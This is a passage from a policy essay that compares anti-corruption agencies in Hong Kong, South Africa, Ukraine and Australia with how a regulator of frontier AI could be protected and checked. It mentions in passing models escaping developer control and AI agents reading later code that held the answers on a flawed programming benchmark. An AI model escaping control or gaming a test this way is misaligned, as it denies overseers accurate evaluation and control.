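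The deadline makes the problem worse because the review is weakest when CAISI is busiest. It would also give developers a reason to lobby for a smaller CAISI budget. Khan suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs out of time. Anthropic's proposal from the same month would let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests.

There are good arguments against a veto. OpenAI wants developers to be able to release models in stages and learn from their use, and it prefers several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper. A delay can also harm people outside the company, such as security teams that may need a new model to find software flaws before attackers do. A foreign rival, meanwhile, may not have to wait.

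Error is probably the bigger problem. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has come in improving itself. An official could block a safe model because of a bad test, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. Officials may also tend to refuse approval, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom notice the benefits of a model that was never released.

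Whether a regulator should have a veto over new models depends on how much harm a dangerous model would cause. Suppose that 1% of new models are dangerous, and that the regulator's tests catch half of those but also wrongly stop 10% of safe models. Each wrongful delay costs society $500 million. The regulator then stops a safe model in 9.9% of reviews, at an average cost of $49.5 million per review, and a dangerous one in 0.5%. The veto is worth having only if a dangerous model would cause more than $9.9 billion in harm on average. SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, so under these assumptions a veto would be justified for much larger catastrophes but not for the smallest ones. Better tests would lower the $9.9 billion threshold.

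A temporary hold would limit the harm from mistakes. The regulator could stop a release for 30 days on published grounds, and would then need a judge's approval to extend the hold. A wrongly blocked company would usually lose a month, and a regulator that needed more time could ask for it. Hong Kong's courts supervise the ICAC's most intrusive powers in a similar way, but a judge would probably find a dispute over a model's safety much harder to assess than a request to search an office.

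## How agencies survive retaliation from those they investigate

Powerful people have a reason to fight an agency that can expose or punish them, and some can rewrite the laws that govern it. Police officers in Hong Kong and politicians in South Africa, South Australia and Ukraine acted against an anti-corruption agency while it was investigating them or their colleagues. The Hong Kong and Ukrainian agencies kept most of their powers, but South Australia's commission lost many of its powers and South Africa's unit closed.

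### The Hong Kong police revolt of 1977

By 1977 the ICAC had moved on from individual suspects like Godber to groups of police officers who shared bribes. On 28 October thousands of officers gathered to protest, and some broke into an ICAC office and assaulted its staff.

On 5 November Governor MacLehose announced a partial amnesty, under which the ICAC would normally take no action over offences committed before 1 January 1977. He made exceptions for suspects who had already been questioned by the ICAC, faced an arrest warrant or had left Hong Kong, and for crimes too serious to ignore. Some officers demanded more, but he refused. Two days later the legislature held an emergency session to make it easier to dismiss police who disobeyed orders. The revolt then died down.

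The amnesty let many corrupt officers keep their jobs and their money, but the ICAC could still investigate any new offence. The ICAC's ordinance did not protect it from the Governor. It probably survived because the Governor, MacLehose, had created it to restore public confidence and would have lost that confidence by closing it.

MacLehose had to bargain because he could not run the colony without the police. A government that relied on a few AI companies for defence or public services might have to bargain with them too. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. The comparison is only moderately strong, because a government can usually buy from another developer, whereas MacLehose could not have hired another police force.

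A new AI regulator could also copy the amnesty by agreeing not to punish violations committed before a certain date if developers disclosed them. Companies would then have one less reason to oppose the regulator. The offer shouldn't cover a danger that still exists, such as a model in use without a promised safeguard.

### South Africa's Scorpions and the Glenister ruling

The Scorpions were a unit of South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority in which investigators and prosecutors worked together. They investigated the national police commissioner, Jackie Selebi, who later went to prison for corruption, and Jacob Zuma, who was then deputy president. In 2005 a court convicted Zuma's financial adviser of bribing him.

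At its December 2007 conference, the governing African National Congress elected Zuma as its leader and resolved to dissolve the Scorpions. Parliament did so the following year by ordinary law and gave their work to a new police unit, the Hawks. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Zuma in April 2009, and he became president the next month.

The Scorpions had made themselves easier to attack. Recordings suggested that their head had discussed the timing of the charges with Zuma's political opponents, and prosecutors gave this as their reason for dropping the case. A court later found that decision irrational, but the recordings had already supported Zuma's claim that the unit was taking sides.

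Hugh Glenister, a businessman, went to court to challenge the change. In March 2011 the Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to four that South Africa must have an adequately independent anti-corruption body, although its constitution does not mention one. The majority reasoned in three steps:

- The constitution requires the state to protect people's basic rights, and corruption makes it less able to do so.
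- Courts must consider international law when they interpret those rights, and South Africa had joined treaties, including the UN Convention against Corruption, that require independent anti-corruption bodies.
- Reasonable steps to protect people's rights must therefore include creating such a body.

The majority found that the Hawks had too little job security and that a committee of ministers had too much influence over their work. The minority thought the existing safeguards were sufficient.

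The ruling did not bring back the Scorpions. The judges accepted that the new body could be part of the police, and they gave Parliament 18 months to fix the law. When the court ruled, the old unit had been gone for about two years and its staff had scattered.

South Africa now has another specialised unit, the Investigating Directorate Against Corruption, again inside the National Prosecuting Authority. In *Why SA needs an independent anti-corruption agency*, Singh (2026) calls it a "half measure" that falls short of the Glenister ruling. No special rules govern how its head is appointed or removed, and the prosecuting authority doesn't control its own budget. Singh works for a group that campaigns for a new agency, but he admits people could abuse power in a better-designed agency too.

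### South Australia's cuts in 2021

In September 2021, South Australia's parliament took away its anti-corruption commission's powers over misconduct and maladministration, leaving it able to investigate only criminal corruption, according to The Conversation's *Are anti-corruption commissions, and their role, set to come under new attack*. Parliament also limited what the commissioner, Ann Vanstone, could report publicly about her investigations. It passed the changes at "lightning speed" while inquiries into alleged serious misconduct by its own members were unfinished. Vanstone said the changes had "decimated" her powers to investigate corruption.

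Part of the reform made sense, because the state's ombudsman already dealt with maladministration and two bodies had been doing the same job. But the ombudsman was poorly suited to handling official misconduct, and corruption often starts with conduct that breaks no criminal law, such as hiding a conflict of interest. The article also warns that anti-corruption agencies may be popular at first but soon have few powerful allies.

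Lawmakers could weaken an AI regulator in the same way, by narrowing the definition of a violation. If the regulator could investigate only risks of mass death or billion-dollar damage, it might be unable to investigate a developer that skipped a promised test. This inference is strong because any regulator depends on the legal definition of what it enforces.

### Ukraine's nine days in July 2025

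Ukraine created its National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) and a specialised prosecutor's office after the revolution of 2014. In June 2025 NABU charged a deputy prime minister, and the media reported that the bureau was preparing charges against Tymur Mindich, a close associate of President Volodymyr Zelensky.

On 21 July the state security service searched both agencies without warrants, alleging that some detectives were working with Russia. The next day parliament voted 263 to 13 for a law it had not published beforehand, and Zelensky signed it within hours. OSW's *Ukraine*, an analysis by a Warsaw research institute, explains that the law gave the Prosecutor General access to every NABU case and let him give its investigators binding instructions. If they disobeyed, he could hand their cases to another body. OSW describes him as closely aligned with the president's office.

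Protests broke out the same day, the first mass demonstrations since Russia's full-scale invasion. The EU froze $1.7 billion in non-military aid, according to NHPR's *Ukraine approves law restoring independence of anti-graft watchdogs following backlash* (2025). The International Monetary Fund warned that it might withhold another $4.8 billion. On 31 July parliament reversed most of the law by 331 votes to none.

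Staff from both agencies had helped draft the new law. It lets the Prosecutor General move a NABU case only if the war prevents the responsible body from working, a situation OSW considers highly unlikely. NABU's officers must now take polygraph tests, which OSW thinks may serve to justify the government's earlier claims about Russian infiltration.

In Ukraine, protesters and foreign funders acted at almost the same time, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more. OSW thinks the government expected neither reaction and that the protests emboldened the funders. Protest alone failed in Indonesia. Students demonstrated across the country after the 2019 law on the KPK, but the law stayed in force, and Indonesia did not depend on foreign aid as Ukraine did.

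NABU soon used its regained independence. In November 2025 it accused Mindich of organising a bribery scheme at the state nuclear power company, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after NABU detectives searched his home.

### Article 57 and public support in Hong Kong

Since 1997 the ICAC has had a constitutional guarantee that the Scorpions lacked. Article 57 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution under Chinese rule, requires the territory to have a commission against corruption that functions independently and is accountable to the Chief Executive. Hong Kong's legislature therefore can't abolish it by ordinary law. But the article doesn't cover the agency's powers, budget or the Commissioner's job security, and Beijing can interpret or amend the Basic Law.

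Article 57 also does little to settle doubts about particular decisions. In 2016 the Commissioner removed Rebecca Li, the acting head of operations, while the ICAC was looking into payments to the Chief Executive, Leung Chun-ying. The Commissioner said he had made the decision alone, because of her performance. That may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check under Article 57.

A 2023 study tested whether public opinion has protected the ICAC. It combined the ICAC's annual numbers of complaints, investigations, prosecutions and convictions from 1974 to 2019 with the ICAC's surveys of about 1,500 residents a year from 1992 to 2019.

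The study first compared years with different levels of public support for the ICAC. The agency averaged 3,251 investigations a year when support was above the median, and 2,319 in the other years. The average was highest, at 3,775, when support for the ICAC was high and approval of the government was low. In those years it investigated about 91% of complaints.

The researchers then compared individual answers. Among people who thought corruption was widespread in government, those who rated the ICAC's effectiveness one point higher on a five-point scale were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be willing to report corruption, compared with 2.7 points among everyone else. People who thought the government corrupt were also less likely to want tighter limits on an effective ICAC. Both differences between the groups appeared mainly after 1997.

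People who thought the government was clean were generally more willing to report corruption. Among those who distrusted the government, willingness to report depended much more on whether they thought the ICAC was effective. Distrust of the government strengthened support for the agency only in this sense.

The results do not show that public support kept the ICAC independent. Someone's willingness to file a complaint is weak evidence of whether a Chief Executive tried to stop a case and failed. The ICAC ran the surveys itself, and the researchers thought they had too few years of data for a regression on the annual figures. Complaints rose around 1993 and 1997, probably because of growing trade with mainland China, and this would have led to more investigations regardless of public opinion of the government. Arrests of senior officials can also make a government unpopular, so cause and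 effect may run the other way. The data end before Beijing imposed its national security law in 2020.

Two Baltic agencies provide some further support for the theory. Latvia's agency worked hard to publicise its cases, and crowds protested in its defence when the prime minister tried to remove its director in 2007. Lithuania's agency was more secretive and had few allies in the press or among campaigners when it raided leading politicians' offices before the 2004 election. Its director then resigned under pressure.

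### Campaign money, pre-emption and China

In the United States, most resistance to AI oversight comes before an overseer exists, and opponents of a federal regulator have had nothing to repeal. VandeHei and Allen pointed out in an Axios column that eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

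One way to resist oversight is to spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Other legislators could see that sponsoring a similar bill might draw the same opposition. The comparison with retaliation against an anti-corruption agency is loose, however, because campaign spending is legal, voters make the final decision, and Anthropic has funded groups on the other side.

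Companies can also ask Congress to pre-empt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed a three-year ban. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their draft would have barred states from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

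Developers have a reasonable argument for pre-emption, because fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and one strong federal law could work better. But if the federal law is weak, pre-emption could have much the same effect as South Australia's reform, leaving California's Office of Emergency Services with its staff but few AI rules to apply.

Supporters of pre-emption often cite competition with China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from burdensome state laws, which it said could benefit China. Ukraine's government similarly justified its attack on NABU as a defence against Russian infiltration. Both concerns are serious, so an overseer can't dismiss them, but it can ask whether the proposed change would help. Giving a prosecutor control of corruption cases does little to catch spies, and excusing a developer from reporting incidents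 would do little to speed up its research. The competition argument is stronger against a long delay before each release, which could reduce a developer's lead.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Developers also propose how they should be overseen. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that by July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role.

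When Amodei published further proposals on 30 November, David Sacks called them "regulatory capture". He argued that safety rules create fixed costs that large labs can absorb, but that this "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he had said that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

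Sacks complains that the rules would help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals, even if the regulator stayed honest. His complaint is weaker against a law like California's, whose main duties fall only on the largest developers, than against rules that would also cover companies that adapt someone else's model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

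Other critics think Anthropic's proposals are too weak. The federal bill that leaked in October would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to persuade a federal court.

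According to Hashim, the draft would have required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could have certified themselves, and the department could never have set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including in the rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

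Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published framework written as a bill. He said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the main problem, because a draft that a company circulates can become the starting point for negotiations.

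The dispute resumed in December, when Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders talked sensibly about safety laws but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered on 7 December in a post of more than 2,200 words, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in detail in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said that the leaked text was not even a first draft of a full bill and that his team should not have made it look like one. He also said that its pre-emption clause was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He said he had not read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that for a real attempt he would have read every word twice and probably published it.

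Amodei also described his work for stronger laws. In 2024 he drafted several possible structures for California's SB 1047, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. Anthropic later promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believed the company had played a key part in passing Illinois's law. This angered a different group of critics, who asked why the head of a private company was designing American law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some suspected Anthropic of trying to put open-source competitors at a disadvantage.

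Amodei's record on state laws is evidence against the claim that Anthropic only wants weak rules, since those laws would bind Anthropic too. But on Hashim's reading, the leaked draft would have overridden the Illinois law Amodei was proud of. That may have been the drafting error he admitted, but it still favoured the company, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

Lawmakers need AI companies' technical knowledge, so banning the companies from drafting legislative text for them would probably do more harm than good. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress could act on that concern by requiring companies to publish any legislative text they give to its members, so that critics could object before the text shaped a bill.

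### Which protections an AI overseer could have

The protections that anti-corruption agencies have relied on are not equally available to an American AI regulator:

| Protection | Who can remove or weaken it | American AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A legislative majority | A law passed by Congress or a state |
| Constitutional clause | Whoever can amend or interpret the constitution | Very unlikely nationally, but possible in some states |
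| Court rulings | Later judges, or officials who comply slowly | Lawsuits to enforce the regulator's statute |
| Outside funders | The funders, if their priorities change | Government customers, insurers and foreign regulators |
| Public support | A scandal, or years without visible results | A reputation that the regulator has to earn |

A US federal statute would be harder to repeal than South Australia's experience suggests, because 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill. The same rule makes it difficult to create a regulator, and Congress could still cut the regulator's budget.

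California could offer protection closer to that of Article 57. Its voters created the state's privacy agency through a ballot measure in 2020, and legislators may amend that measure only in ways that further its purpose. Voters could protect an AI overseer in the same way. The industry would probably spend heavily against such a measure, and Congress could still pre-empt it, since federal law overrides even a state's constitution.

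American courts are unlikely to copy the Glenister ruling, because they rarely read the US Constitution as requiring the government to protect people from harm. But a statute could let private citizens sue, as Glenister did, if officials stopped the regulator from doing its job. The court would also need the power to suspend changes to the regulator while it heard the case, or it might rule after the staff had left, as happened in South Africa.

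No foreign lender has the influence over Washington that the EU and the International Monetary Fund had over Kyiv. But a government department could refuse to buy models from a developer that had not passed an independent assessment, and an insurer could charge that developer more. If Congress weakened an American regulator, the European AI Office could also keep questioning the same companies about many of the same models. This protection seems fairly dependable because two overseers that answer to different governments are harder to disable than one, although Washington could press the EU to enforce its rules less strictly.

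An overseer can best protect itself by winning public support, which requires findings that people can see. Evaluators who are not allowed to publish what they learn about a company's internal models will struggle to do this. Public support will also be harder to win than it was for the ICAC, because many Hong Kong residents had paid bribes themselves, while few people will ever deal with an AI evaluator. An AI regulator that followed Kwok's advice to pursue major targets first would face its most powerful opponents while it had few defenders. It should therefore choose a first case in which a company broke a specific promise and the evidence can be made public.

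## Who checks the overseer

An agency that can search homes, force people to talk and publish damaging findings can do a lot of harm. It may pursue one party's politicians, protect its own staff or make mistakes. Somebody must be able to correct it without giving the people it investigates a way to stop it.

### Hong Kong's committees and courts

The ICAC takes orders only from the Chief Executive, but several outside groups review its work. One of them, the Operations Review Committee, consists mostly of private citizens, though the Secretary for Justice and the Commissioner of Police also have seats. It receives information on every corruption complaint and the ICAC's response. The ICAC must also account to the committee for searches, investigations that last more than a year and suspects who spend more than six months on bail.

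The ICAC has to consult this committee before it closes an investigation, but not before it opens one. An investigator who wants to drop a case as a favour must therefore justify the decision to outsiders. The timing also limits what a committee member can do to protect a friend, because the investigation is usually well advanced by then. However, the Chief Executive appoints the committee's members, and its small panels have too many minor files to read each one closely.

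A separate complaints committee, set up in 1977, handles non-criminal complaints about the ICAC and its staff. Most of its members come from the Chief Executive's cabinet and the legislature. An internal ICAC unit investigates each complaint and the committee reviews the unit's report, so its members rely largely on facts the agency has collected about itself.

Courts can impose a harsher penalty by stopping a prosecution. In 2005 a Hong Kong judge halted a corruption trial because ICAC officers had secretly recorded a suspect's conversation with a lawyer. A surveillance law passed the next year required approval for such recordings and created a commissioner, always a senior judge, who checks afterwards whether officers kept to the terms of the approval.

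### Timothy Tong's expenses

None of these bodies exposed the ICAC's best-known scandal. In 2013, the government's Director of Audit reported that the ICAC had exceeded the official spending limit at two dinners under Timothy Tong, who headed the agency from 2007 to 2012. Journalists and legislators then looked into the rest of his spending and found numerous meals, gifts and official trips, many involving mainland Chinese officials. By then Tong had joined a mainland political advisory body, which made some people doubt how firmly he would have pursued a case that Beijing disliked.

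The government appointed a review committee, and two committees of the legislature held inquiries. The ICAC also opened a criminal investigation of its own former head, a situation Hong Kong's police chief had warned about in 1973. In January 2016 the Department of Justice announced that it lacked enough evidence to prosecute the former ICAC head.

The Operations Review Committee reviews investigations and the complaints committee responds to complaints, so neither had much reason to read restaurant bills, but an ordinary government auditor did. An AI overseer needs the same kind of routine audit, which should cover travel, gifts and any free use of models from the companies it tests. This inference is strong because it doesn't depend on anything specific to corruption investigations.

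### Australia's inspectors and parliamentary committees

Australia's anti-corruption commissions answer to parliamentary committees, and several also have an inspector, an independent official who examines complaints about the commission. An inspector can read the commission's files and publish criticism but cannot take over its cases.

Gail Furness, a senior barrister, is the inspector for both the New South Wales ICAC and the federal commission. She told a Victorian parliamentary committee that most people who complain to her say the commission gave them no chance to respond (Parliament of Victoria, *Inquiry into the Adequacy of the Legislative Framework*, 2025). She then reads the transcript and the letters, and in every such case she thought the person had been given a chance, whether or not they used it.

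Her 2023 audit of witness welfare, which followed several suicides, had more effect. She concluded that witnesses need a designated contact outside the investigation team. The New South Wales ICAC now discusses witness welfare in every investigation and offers witnesses a counselling service separate from the one for its staff. It has also tried comfort dogs.

Furness thinks the ICAC's detailed annual report is the right way to hold it accountable for which complaints it pursues. But readers can't tell from totals whether an agency dropped a particular case to protect somebody. Hong Kong's committee sees individual cases, so it has a better chance of noticing. Furness also recommended the New South Wales commission as a model for Australia. She may be right, but an inspector who works with an agency for years can come to share its point of view.

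Parliamentary committees have fewer ties to the agency but more to the people it investigates. Gabrielle Appleby and William Partlett, two law professors, write in The Point that government members dominate many of these committees. They want to end that dominance and give every agency with coercive powers an independent inspector.

### Paul Brereton and the federal commission

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) opened on 1 July 2023 under Paul Brereton, a former judge and a major general in the army reserve. Within a week, a royal commission referred six public officials to it over Robodebt, a scheme through which the government had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. In June 2024 the NACC announced that it would not investigate them, saying in essence that an investigation would not add value in the public interest. It said that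 Brereton, who knew one of the six, had left the decision to a deputy.

Furness investigated and asked a former judge to examine how the NACC had handled the conflict of interest. His findings are in Robertson (2025), *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*. According to the NACC Inspector's *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (2024), the main issue was that Brereton stayed involved in the discussions after declaring the conflict. Johnson (2024) reports that Furness concluded this was "officer misconduct". The term sounds worse than what she found, because the NACC's law also applies it to lawful conduct that arises from a mistake, and she put Brereton's conduct in that category. An outsider reconsidered the decision on her recommendation, and in 2025 the NACC agreed to investigate the six.

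A second conflict of interest concerned the military. Brereton had led an inquiry into Australian war crimes in Afghanistan for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force. According to statements released by NACC (2026), he kept giving that office occasional unpaid advice after June 2023, although the NACC handles corruption complaints about Defence. In October 2025 he withdrew from all Defence referrals.

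The Attorney-General (2026) acknowledged in a letter that Brereton, before he was appointed, had told her predecessor that he would keep his unpaid military position. It is less clear what his colleagues knew. In an opinion article, *Systemic corruption at the NACC is a culture, not a legalistic nuance*, Begley (2026) writes that none of the NACC's other senior officers knew of his continuing connection. But Brereton says in a letter released by NACC (2026) that he raised possible conflicts with them at a meeting on 3 July 2023. Both accounts could be true if the officers knew of his military titles but not of the advice.

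The parliamentary committee questioned Brereton repeatedly and exchanged letters with him about his withdrawal from Defence cases (Parliament of Australia's *Correspondence*). Furness gave notice of a new investigation on 6 February 2026. On 25 May Brereton resigned, effective 6 July, about two years early (NACC's *Resignation of National Anti-Corruption Commissioner* (2026)). The NACC already had a draft of Furness's report, according to AAP's *Federal anti-corruption boss resigns two years early*. On 26 May Brereton told senators that the NACC had paid a law firm A$240,000 to answer Furness's preliminary findings, and that he did not think he could have handled the matter better (The Nightly's *Outgoing anti-corruption chief Paul Brereton being investigated over ‘personal conduct’ complaint* (2026)).

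Furness then dropped the investigation, giving her reasons in a statement on 8 July. According to Begley's summary, she saw the problem as personal, not systemic, so Brereton's resignation had largely dealt with it. The NACC had also changed its rules to make commissioners share their interests with one another, and continuing would have cost public money. The investigation therefore ended without a final public finding over Defence, although there is a finding against Brereton over Robodebt.

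Her reasons are respectable, but the result is unsatisfying because an official who expects a bad report can avoid it by leaving, and the public never learns whether the criticism was fair. An inspector who has already written a draft should normally publish a final version, with the official's reply. In October the government chose Robert McClelland, a judge who had been attorney-general in an earlier Labor government, as the next commissioner (Doraisamy (2026), *Former A-G McLelland to lead National Anti-Corruption Commission*). Labor is in power again, so conflicts of interest may well recur.

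AI oversight will have many such conflicts, because experts in the field have worked together, married one another or invested in one another's companies. The Robodebt case suggests that declaring a conflict is not enough. The conflicted person should also leave the room when the matter is discussed and stop receiving papers about it, and colleagues should know why so that they can object if the person stays involved.

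### Ukraine's agencies and their critics

Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies face a more serious accusation. In August 2026 *The Economist* wrote that NABU, the specialised prosecutor's office and the High Anti-Corruption Court had become "a law unto themselves" and in effect a parallel government. KP.UA's *«Це політична зброя»*, a Ukrainian news report on the article, adds that even people close to NABU worried about its politicisation. The magazine was particularly concerned that the agencies could use the private information they collect as a political weapon.

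NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, called this talk of politicisation extremely dangerous. He argued at a panel discussion, summarised in LB.ua's *Семен Кривонос* (2026), that martial law is no reason to stop investigating corruption and that his bureau's only "red line" is the law.

Three days after the summary appeared, Prosecutor General Ruslan Kravchenko announced charges against Kryvonos, including an allegation that he had used false paternity documents to escape punishment in an old vote-buying case. Kryvonos called the accusations fabricated. NABU had just searched Kravchenko's office and charged one of his close associates, and Kravchenko was leaving his post. That evening, his own office described the reported charges as both "not true" and "canceled", according to *Disgraced top prosecutor’s attack on anti-corruption bodies may trigger a political crisis* (Sukhov, 2026).

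In November the head of a parliamentary inquiry repeated the allegation and said that supporting NABU's independence did not excuse its leaders (Бережна (2026), *Голова парламентської ТСК в ефірі "Бутусов Плюс" заявив, що підтримка незалежності НАБУ*).

He is right in principle. But parliament tried to put NABU under the Prosecutor General in July 2025, so it is hardly neutral, and neither was Kravchenko. Kryvonos's answer is also incomplete, because an agency can obey the law in every case and still choose its cases, or when to announce them, for political effect. Ukraine needs someone outside both camps to review those choices. International experts completed the first external audit of NABU in 2025, and the Supreme Court can overturn the anti-corruption court's verdicts, so under the formal rules "a law unto themselves" is an exaggeration.

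### Reviewing an investigation or permitting it

Furness reads a file after the commission has acted, whereas Indonesia's KPK, for a time, needed its supervisory board's approval before it could conduct a search or tap a phone. Both arrangements are forms of oversight, but requiring prior approval can easily give the overseer a veto over investigations.

A body whose permission is required can stop an investigation by doing nothing. It does not have to call the suspect innocent or give a reason that anyone could criticise, and evidence may disappear while it waits. By contrast, an inspector who wants to protect somebody has to write a report, and the investigators can keep working in the meantime.

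An investigation is also more likely to be blocked if it needs several permissions. If a board grants 90% of requests and an investigation needs five permissions, the chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, assuming the decisions are independent. The board could therefore block about two in five such investigations while accurately reporting a 90% approval rate.

Hong Kong also relies on judges to approve the most intrusive steps in advance. This is less dangerous because a judge applies a legal test and decides only whether to allow particular intrusions, not whether the investigation should exist. Review afterwards cannot undo a suicide or recover a leaked secret, so prior permission makes most sense for a few steps that could cause irreversible harm. It should come from someone with no stake in the case.

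### How AI oversight could go wrong

Even an honest overseer can lose secrets to hackers. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, disclosed that hackers had broken into its email, including messages about banks' financial condition. Some large banks temporarily stopped sending it information electronically. A body holding several AI developers' training methods, or the models themselves, would attract at least as much interest from spies.

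A regulator that relies on a flawed test could overestimate a model's abilities and delay its release for no good reason. In September 2025, researchers found such a flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Some AI agents could read later versions of the software they had to repair, which already contained the solution.

An overseer may favour one developer over another, or appear to. CAISI reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary, who is responsible for CAISI, presented this as a victory for American AI. The findings may well be correct, and CAISI published details of its tests. But an evaluator whose boss wants one company or country to win will have trouble convincing those who score badly, and the same could happen between two American developers.

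There is already a serious case of political misuse of government power over an AI developer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared it a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that might help a foreign enemy. In March a federal judge in California blocked these measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

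In that case, the government used its power as a customer, not as a safety regulator. Investigative powers can be abused in the same way. In August 2025, another federal judge blocked the Federal Trade Commission's demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation. The commission has since sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies had real safety incidents, so the demands may be proper, but outsiders have less reason to assume so after the Media Matters case.

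### Checks that leave the overseer in charge

Each of these risks gives developers or the White House an argument for controlling the overseer. Narrower checks could deal with most of the danger:

| Risk | Check | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | The most sensitive files stay on secure machines at the developer, and an inspector reviews the access logs | The developer cannot refuse a file or see what evaluators searched for |
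| Technical errors | The developer has two weeks to comment on a draft, and a second team repeats any test that would block a release | The developer cannot approve or rewrite the conclusion |
| Favouring one developer | Comparable models face the same published tests, and staff with a conflict leave the case | A developer cannot reject an evaluator without showing a specific conflict |
| Political misuse | The overseer gives written reasons and logs every contact with the White House about a case, and a court can hear complaints of retaliation | The president cannot open or close a case |

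The overseer should need a judge's permission to copy a model out of the developer's systems, because if the copy were stolen, nobody could reverse the theft. Few other steps should need permission, and ordinary tests and interviews should not.

The inspector would need protection too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector for an AI regulator would be safer at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The president appoints its head, with the Senate's approval, to a single 15-year term, but only Congress can remove the head from office.

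Hong Kong's rule about closing cases would also be worth copying. If a regulator had to consult a panel of outsiders before dropping an investigation, it would be harder for it to do a quiet favour for a developer with friends in government. Panel members would need technical knowledge and would have to be free of financial ties to developers, which leaves a small pool, perhaps mainly academics and retired engineers. The panel would only advise, so a developer would gain little by capturing it.

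Courts are the main protection against a hostile government, but they may be too slow. Anthropic waited about four weeks for its first ruling, and a 30-day hold on a new model could do most of its damage in that time. A company that claims retaliation should therefore get a hearing within days. The hold should stay in place unless the judge finds that the regulator had no genuine safety reason for it.

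## How strong the evidence is, and where the comparison with AI fails

Hong Kong became much less corrupt after it created the ICAC, but it is hard to show how much of the change the agency caused. On average, countries that set up similar agencies have shown little improvement. Even a lesson that holds for corrupt officials may not apply to a company that breaks its own safety promise.

### What Hong Kong's surveys can show

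In the ICAC's surveys of about 1,500 residents a year, the share who thought corruption was common fell from 56% in 1993 to 26% in 2019. The share who had experienced it personally fell from 9.0% to 1.6%, or from about 135 people to about 24, which is far too large a drop to be chance. That share has stayed low. In the survey the ICAC published in 2025, 98.7% of respondents had not come across corruption in the past year.

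These figures are good evidence that everyday corruption became rare, but poor evidence of why. The surveys began 18 years after the ICAC opened, so they missed the period when it broke up the police syndicates. *It takes a whole society* (Johnston, 2022) points out that no corruption index covers Hong Kong before the ICAC either. Meanwhile the city grew rich, and in the 1970s the government legalised off-course betting, which probably reduced the bribes that illegal bookmakers paid to the police. Some people may also hesitate to tell an anti-corruption agency that they have paid a bribe, since paying one is a crime.

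People's impressions of corruption are even harder to interpret than their experience of it. In 2019 about a quarter of Hong Kong residents thought corruption was common, but only about one in sixty had encountered it. Those who thought it common without having encountered it were presumably judging from the news, and an agency that arrests more people creates more news about corruption. Outside opinion can also move differently from residents' views. Hong Kong's score for control of corruption fell from 1.96 in 2010 to about 1.65 in 2020 on the World Bank's scale, which runs from −2.5 to +2.5.

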